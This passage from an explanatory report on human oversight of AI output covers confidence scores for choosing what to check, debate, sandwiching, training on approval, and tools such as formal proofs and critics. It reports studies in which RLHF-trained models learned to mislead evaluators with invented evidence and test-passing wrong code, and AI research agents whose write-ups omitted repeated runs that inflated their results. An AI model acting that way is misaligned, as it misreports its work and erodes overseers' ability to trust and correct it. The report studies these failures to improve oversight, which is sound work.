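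The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works very well on short trivia questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, though these were based on only nine and eight wrong answers, respectively. When they reworded the confidence question, the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

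It works much less well on professional tasks. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, 16 agents stated their confidence in each verdict, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. The more accurate agents were no better at this than the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold reached the reliability target except one that sent every case to a clinician. (Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases right, and did not test it.)

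On some tasks, confidence scores are useless or misleading as a guide to what to check. On an empathy task in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got only 38% of those right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could work out an author's age from a text. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher on wrong answers. When it is higher on wrong answers, sending the low-confidence answers to a person would direct attention away from the errors.

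Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied high-confidence errors more closely. Three small open models answered numerical questions about company filings, and Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. A reviewer who could check only a fifth of all answers, and used the models' own assessments of whether each answer was true or false to choose which to check first, would see only 7% to 23% of these confident errors.

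Wang's alternative was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers. With the probe, the reviewer would see 26% to 40% of the confident errors. But a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of the big AI companies don't have. Wang's probe also worked poorly on a different set of financial questions from its training set.

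Another option is to learn from past corrections. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, used records from an accounting platform where 483 bookkeepers had checked a model's entries 541,621 times. They trained a second model to predict which entries a bookkeeper would leave unchanged. Its AUROC was 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the first model's own confidence. However, an "error" in these records is an entry that a bookkeeper corrected, so the second model can't identify mistakes that bookkeepers overlook.

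*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also compares stated confidence with an improved estimate. These studies allow a rough comparison of how many errors a reviewer would see by checking the least confident fifth of the outputs:

| Order of checking | Share of errors in the first fifth |
|---|---|
| Random | 20% |
| Model's own assessment (Wang, Qwen3-8B) | 37% |
| Stated confidence (*Confidence Comes from Experience*) | 45% |
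| Probe (Wang, Qwen3-8B) | 45% |
| Experience-based estimate (*Confidence Comes from Experience*) | 50% |
| Model's own confidence (Sinha and Pandey) | 64% |
| Prediction from past corrections (Sinha and Pandey) | 71% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the tasks and error rates differ. For example, Qwen3-8B got 30% of the financial questions wrong, so even a perfect order could have put only two-thirds of its errors in the first fifth. Still, every method in the table is clearly better than chance, though each leaves at least 29% of the errors in the unchecked part. Reviewers can use confidence to decide what to look at first on tasks where someone has tested it, but not to show that the rest needs no checking.

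Ranking outputs also avoids a problem with fixed thresholds, which can flag very different numbers of outputs when the instructions to the model change. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 topics with eight versions of the instructions. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 selected 0.9% of answers with one version and 41.0% with another. For 10,000 outputs, that would mean 90 checks with the first version and 4,100 with the second.

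The lowest figure partly reflects how Yorke extracted the scores. In that version the model reasoned before it answered, and the score may have belonged to a word before the final answer. An organisation could easily make the same mistake and take the small number of flags to mean that the output had few errors.

### Errors that a reviewer can repair

A reviewer can't do much with some errors even after finding them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore propose ranking answers by:

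review value = chance of error × ease of repair × impact / cost of checking

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with time to check only 144. When answers were ranked by the chance of error alone, nearly all of the 144 selected were wrong, but the evidence supplied a definite correction for only about 43 of them. With the new ranking, it did so for about 102.

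The formula can rank a serious error below a trivial one. Park and colleagues gave a wrong number 1 for both ease of repair and impact, and a wrong conclusion 0.2 for ease and 3 for impact. If both are equally likely to be errors, the number scores 1 and the conclusion 0.6, so the reviewer sees the number first although an error in the conclusion does three times the damage. In the test, claims that overstated their scope never reached the reviewer, and when Park and colleagues weighted the unchecked errors by impact, the new ranking left a higher total than the old one.

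That may be acceptable for written answers if the aim is to fix as many as possible. It seems wrong for an agent's risky actions, because a reviewer who can't repair a bad command can still block it, and Park and colleagues give no credit for blocking. They also ran their test without people, so they assumed how easily a reviewer would repair each kind of error.

### Making one correction count many times

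A reviewer's time also goes further if each correction prevents later errors. For example, Wu and Jain's captioning system, EvolveCaptions, retrains a speech recogniser on new recordings of the words a listener has corrected. The hearing partners corrected or flagged about 72 places per session, in roughly 3,000 words of speech. Without retraining, each edit would have improved the caption in one place and had no effect on the captions for the next script.

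The more specific the errors are, the less widely the corrections help. Speakers whose captions were initially worst gained most. One speaker's word error rate fell from above 100% to 63%, still far too high for the captions to be readable, while two speakers whose captions were already fairly good gained very little. Training the recogniser on other people's impaired speech helped less than training it on the speaker's own. The corrections therefore mainly adapted the software to one person's voice, and a new speaker would have to start again.

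Frequent errors are also more worth correcting when the software can reuse the correction. One of the hearing partners concentrated on words that went wrong several times. If a word will come up 20 more times and one correction teaches it to the software, that correction is worth 20 ordinary ones. A rare error is worth correcting only if that one instance matters. Random sampling works well for choosing which errors to teach the software because it tends to find common ones.

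Developers of language models reuse human judgements on a much larger scale, although Wu and Jain don't make this comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer people would prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. A limited number of comparisons thus influences a vast number of answers that no one checks.

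The two methods handle human error differently. If a hearing partner mishears a word, EvolveCaptions generates a sentence containing the wrong word, but the speaker reads that sentence aloud, so the recording still matches the text. The mistake wastes a few seconds without teaching the software anything false. Human feedback has no such safeguard. If people prefer a convincing false answer to a clumsy true one, the second model learns that preference and applies it everywhere.

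Sinha and Pandey found that some bookkeepers' corrections are far less reliable than others'. Among bookkeepers who rarely changed their own decisions, 99.2% of one group's corrections stood, but colleagues overturned all but 5.2% of another group's. The second group worked faster and scored higher on a measure of expertise based on speed and consistency. But about 99% of all corrections on the platform stood, so this group can have made only a small share of them. The platform trains its model on the bookkeepers' corrections, and when several people have handled the same kind of transaction, it uses the majority's choice. This limits the influence of one careless person but doesn't help with mistakes that most reviewers make.

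Those shared mistakes can also make a system look better than it is after training. Suppose a machine makes 200 faults in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers can recognise only 100 of them. If training on their corrections eliminates 80 of those 100, the total number of faults falls by 40%, from 200 to 120, but the number reviewers can recognise falls by 80%, from 100 to 20. An organisation that counts corrections would conclude that the machine had improved twice as much as it had. Its reviewers would also recognise only a sixth of the remaining faults, down from half before training.

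## Whether a non-expert can tell that the output is wrong

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer notices a fixed share of faults, often half. But that share depends on what the reviewer can compare the output with. Someone correcting captions can hear the speaker and lacks only time, while someone reviewing a mathematical proof, a diagnosis or a change to thousands of lines of code may have all day and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

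### What makes output easy to judge

A person correcting captions can compare them with the speaker's voice. The voice is a reference, meaning something separate from the machine's output that shows what the output should be. When an AI system summarises a document, the document is the reference.

Some output is easy to judge without a reference because checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 requires trying many candidates, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

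The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to make the comparison. Someone who can't read Finnish can't check an AI translation against the Finnish original.

Tasks combine these conditions in different ways. None of the studies in this section sorts tasks like this, and individual cases vary:

| Task | Is a reference at hand? | Is checking easier than producing? | Does a non-expert know enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
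| Correcting everyday words in a caption | Yes, the voice | Yes, if errors are few | Yes |
| Comparing the figures in a summary with the original report | Yes, the report | Yes | Yes |
| Confirming the factors of a number | No | Yes, by far | Yes |
| Checking a translation from an unfamiliar language | Yes, the original | Yes, for someone who reads both | No |
| Reviewing a diagnosis | Partly, the patient's record | Somewhat | No |
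| Reviewing a research proof | No | Usually, for a specialist | No |
| Approving a large code change | Partly, the tests | Often not | Rarely |

In the medical case, a reviewer could have the right documents and still miss an error. To decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, the agents that Chatrath and colleagues tested had to establish the patient's normal level of creatinine, a substance that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. They then had to find the time of the scan, follow the later readings, rule out long-term dialysis and apply a clinical standard. A careful layperson could confirm that every reading in the agent's report matches the record. But if the agent had not checked for dialysis, the layperson would probably not know that anything was missing.

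### Captions that the corrector cannot judge

Captioning moves down this table when the vocabulary gets difficult. In a mathematics lecture, "discrete" and "discreet" sound identical, so only someone who knows a little of the subject can tell which one belongs in the caption. With an unfamiliar drug name, a corrector can hear roughly what the speaker said but cannot tell whether the spelling on the screen belongs to a real drug, or to the right one. A glossary would give the corrector something besides the audio to check such words against. Without one, the corrector is guessing, and a wrong guess may look more convincing than the garbled word it replaced.

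Even people with the right answer in front of them miss many errors. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 people read short sentences aloud. A speech recogniser transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once while the correct sentence stayed on the screen. Participants located only 49% of the errors: 62% of the missing words, 49% of the substituted words, and just 2% of the words the recogniser had added. At normal speed, they could tell whether a transcript contained any error 84.7% of the time when the words were common, and 75.6% when the sentence included a rare word such as a name or an abbreviation.

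Yet 94% of them agreed that errors were easy to identify at that speed. They heard the transcript and read the reference, which is the reverse of a corrector's task, and they couldn't replay anything. A reference makes it possible to notice errors but doesn't ensure that people will, since the Stuttgart editors also had one and still left two-thirds of the errors in place.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

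Bowman and colleagues designed their 2022 experiment for people who can't judge the answers on their own. It used sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result afterwards. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts.

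Five people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from a test called MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories from a dataset called QuALITY. They had five minutes for each question, although reading one of the stories takes 15 to 30. Both groups could chat with a language model as much as they liked, and then answered 100 different questions without it:

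| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results exclude one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without the model (84% and 89%). Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still well below the results with the model. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few participants.

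The participants' notes suggest why the model helped. For the story questions, they asked it for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for the quotation. They had no time to answer the question themselves, but they could compare the quotation with the story, which put them in much the same position as a caption corrector. The exam questions came with no text to search, so participants asked for facts one at a time, restarted the conversation and looked for contradictions. This method catches errors that change each time, but not a mistake the model repeats. Combining votes raised accuracy by nine points on the story questions and by less than three on the exam questions, perhaps because participants all relied on the same model for facts they couldn't look up.

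Participants also became overconfident. When the combined vote of the four people reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 88% of the time on the stories and 81% on the exam questions. Unlike real reviewers, they learned the correct answer after every question and could work out when to trust the model. This feedback seems to have helped little, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves.

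The conditions that made this experiment work are disappearing. In 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* collected answers from over 420 people to a wider set of questions. The majority answer was right on 49.9% of the test questions, while GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was right on 68.9%. A system that chose between the two answers based on their confidence reached 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a system that always chose correctly would have reached just under 78%.

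This was a different kind of collaboration, since people answered alone and never questioned the model. When they saw the model's top two answers to the questions it was least sure of, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. In 2022, people with a model beat the model by about ten points. Models much stronger than GPT-5-mini exist by late 2026, so non-experts probably have even less to add on questions like these.

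People may have more to add when judging whether an AI is deceiving someone. In one of the three deception datasets, people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%. But that is a difference of one question out of 60, and the model did better on the other two datasets.

### Listening to two sides

Debate is meant to make up for the judge's lack of knowledge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing system points it out. They usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong, which is closer to what most chatbot users get.

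The largest recent experiments with people are in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The second study recruited 507 people to answer questions about little-known science and technology, such as the early history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

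| Study | What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | Debate, with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate helped people and a single adviser did not. The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but guessing between two statements would get 50%. With about 100 people in each of the five experiments, 57.6% could easily be the result of people giving up their false beliefs and guessing. The group vote is better evidence that debate can lead people to the truth. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to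 chance.

The single adviser's poor results matter because most reviewers hear only one side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study that varied how capable the adviser was. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and judges agreed with a stronger adviser more often, so they became less accurate.

Carro and colleagues review earlier debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about the QuALITY stories did not help judges. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. A broad 2024 comparison found no consistent benefit when the debaters and the judge had the same information. A 2026 study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

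Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is also risky. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, though that fall may be due to chance (p = 0.068). Debate may also become less reliable when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of oversight in four games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no one has documented a leading AI company using such methods in production.

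### Training on approval

Developers typically train a speech recogniser on recordings with correct transcripts, and the training penalises a wrong word whether or not a listener would notice it. Some errors are hard to spot because they sound like the right word, but the training doesn't reward them for being hard to spot.

Training on human approval favours errors that people miss. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing, and reviewers approve 30% of the clumsy ones and 60% of the convincing ones. If each round of training makes a style more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, convincing errors are twice as common as clumsy ones after one round and 32 times as common after five. The model is still wrong just as often, but reviewers now approve 59% of its wrong answers instead of 45%. Real training is more complicated, but it also favours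 convincing errors, even if no one intends to mislead anybody.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in practice. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained small language models to answer QuALITY questions and write short programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether the output came from before or after the training:

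| Task and training signal | Wrong output accepted, before | After | All judgements wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, trained to pass two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, evaluators approved the models' output more often, although the models were hardly any more accurate. On the first task, evaluators chose between two answers and were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

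Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards, they were consistent and included invented statistics or quotations chosen to support the answer. The wrong programs became more tangled, so evaluators stopped following the code and relied on running tests. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Programs from the untrained model usually failed the first one. In one example, a program passed all the evaluator's tests but failed nearly three-quarters of the benchmark's own tests.

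When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the problem came from the training signal rather than the training method. A speech recogniser trained on correct transcripts resembles the models trained on true correctness. A captioning service could recreate the problem by training its recogniser to need as few corrections as possible, because every error that correctors overlooked would then count as a success.

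The experiment's models were tiny by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. For programs, the training signal only imitated human judgement. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This signal agreed with people's judgements almost as well as the people agreed with each other, but it also made the model likely to learn to pass simple tests.

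More recent work looks for ways to prevent the problem. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of models trained through debate. In one, these models exploited flaws in the reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge made the models better at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge.

### When the reference is wrong

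For difficult work, the reference solution may itself contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, all supplied by specialists. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without human hints, at an average cost of under $3.

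Astra initially scored lower because Chandra and colleagues marked several of its answers wrong for differing from the specialists' solutions. When they rechecked these cases with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions every time. A non-expert with the original answer key would have rejected these correct answers without discovering the mistake.

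As machines improve, the answer key is more often the one that is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and a machine on 20%, never on the same ones. The key is then wrong in 5 of every 25 disagreements, or 20%. If the machine's error rate drops to 2%, the key is wrong in 5 of every 7, or 71%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it audited, including wrong reference solutions. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the cases it examined.

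A disagreement still helps a specialist see where to look. But it can't reveal a mistake that the specialist and the machine both made, and a reviewer without the specialist's knowledge can't tell which side is wrong.

A reviewer may also have nothing to check the output against except the machine's own account of what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two AI agents each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a technique for training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

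The write-ups by the two AI agents, Fable 5 and Sol, made their research look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the agents' techniques at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the benefit of having an AI do it. They don't know whether the agents were cheating or confused, and the test doesn't show that training on approval caused the behaviour.

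The write-ups misled mostly by omission. According to Owen and Bye, they weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who confirmed each sentence could have approved the whole text. A caption corrector can hear the words that the software left out, but a reader of a research report has nothing comparable without going through the experiment records and knowing to look for repeated runs.

Specialists who have already done the same research are much better able to tell when the output is wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* took the questions from two unpublished papers and had those papers' authors judge what AI agents produced in six days. The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results without hesitation. Their judgment is about as good a reference as research allows, but it is available only for questions that people have already worked on.

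### Tools that make checking easier

Other methods can give a non-expert part of the caption corrector's advantage. The most powerful is a machine-checked proof. If an AI system writes its proof in a formal language, a program can verify every step. The reviewer then only has to read the statement being proved and can skip the argument, which may run to thousands of lines.

A person with no training in mathematics can be sure that a formal proof is valid without understanding it. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and a well-known conjecture about percolation among the problems that AI agents have solved, both with formal proofs. They add that in some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

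The person must still judge whether the statement means what they wanted. Suppose a programmer who needs software to sort a list requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will confirm that it does. Ghanem makes the general point that checking a product against its specification doesn't catch mistakes in the specification. Non-experts may find writing the specification as hard as judging the product. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with people who direct an AI's software work but can neither fully specify what they want nor verify the result.

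Tests are easier to write than proofs, and anyone can read the result. But they cover only the cases someone thought to try. If a program is wrong on 5% of possible inputs, four random tests will all pass 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and 34 tests, the average number in the benchmark Wen and colleagues used, will all pass 17% of the time. Those figures assume the errors are unrelated to the tests. If training has taught a model to get the commonly tested cases right, its remaining errors will be in other cases, which more tests of the same kind will not find. Tests written by someone else and kept out of training should work better.

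Passing ordinary tests is also weak evidence that a program is secure, because the tests check its intended behavior and not what an attacker could make it do. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

An AI critic can help by pointing out possible flaws in the output, so the reviewer examines a few specific places instead of searching the whole. Critics can be very good at finding flaws. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, as well as 18 previously unknown ones in real software. A non-expert can confirm some of a critic's objections directly, for example by running a program on an input that the critic says will crash it.

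Some of an AI critic's objections take as much knowledge to judge as the output itself, and a reviewer who accepts a false one may spoil correct work. Whatever the critic misses also goes unchecked, and a critic built on the model that produced the output is likely to miss the same things. Wen and colleagues note that a 2022 study tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on aids for human reviewers has not used such errors. Without these tests, it is hard to know how well critiques work on errors that training has made convincing.

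Splitting a task into parts can also make it manageable for a non-expert. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about the QuALITY stories, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on questions that required a web search. The exact gains are unreliable because the samples were small. There were only about 30 story questions and 15 academic ones, and the researchers set some of those aside for calibration.

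Splitting the question into smaller ones did not improve results on any of the three deception datasets. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions were about what a conversation discussed, not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. If so, each could be answered correctly without anyone checking for deception. The model also chose the smaller questions, and a reviewer who sees only those has to trust that choice unless they know enough to question it.
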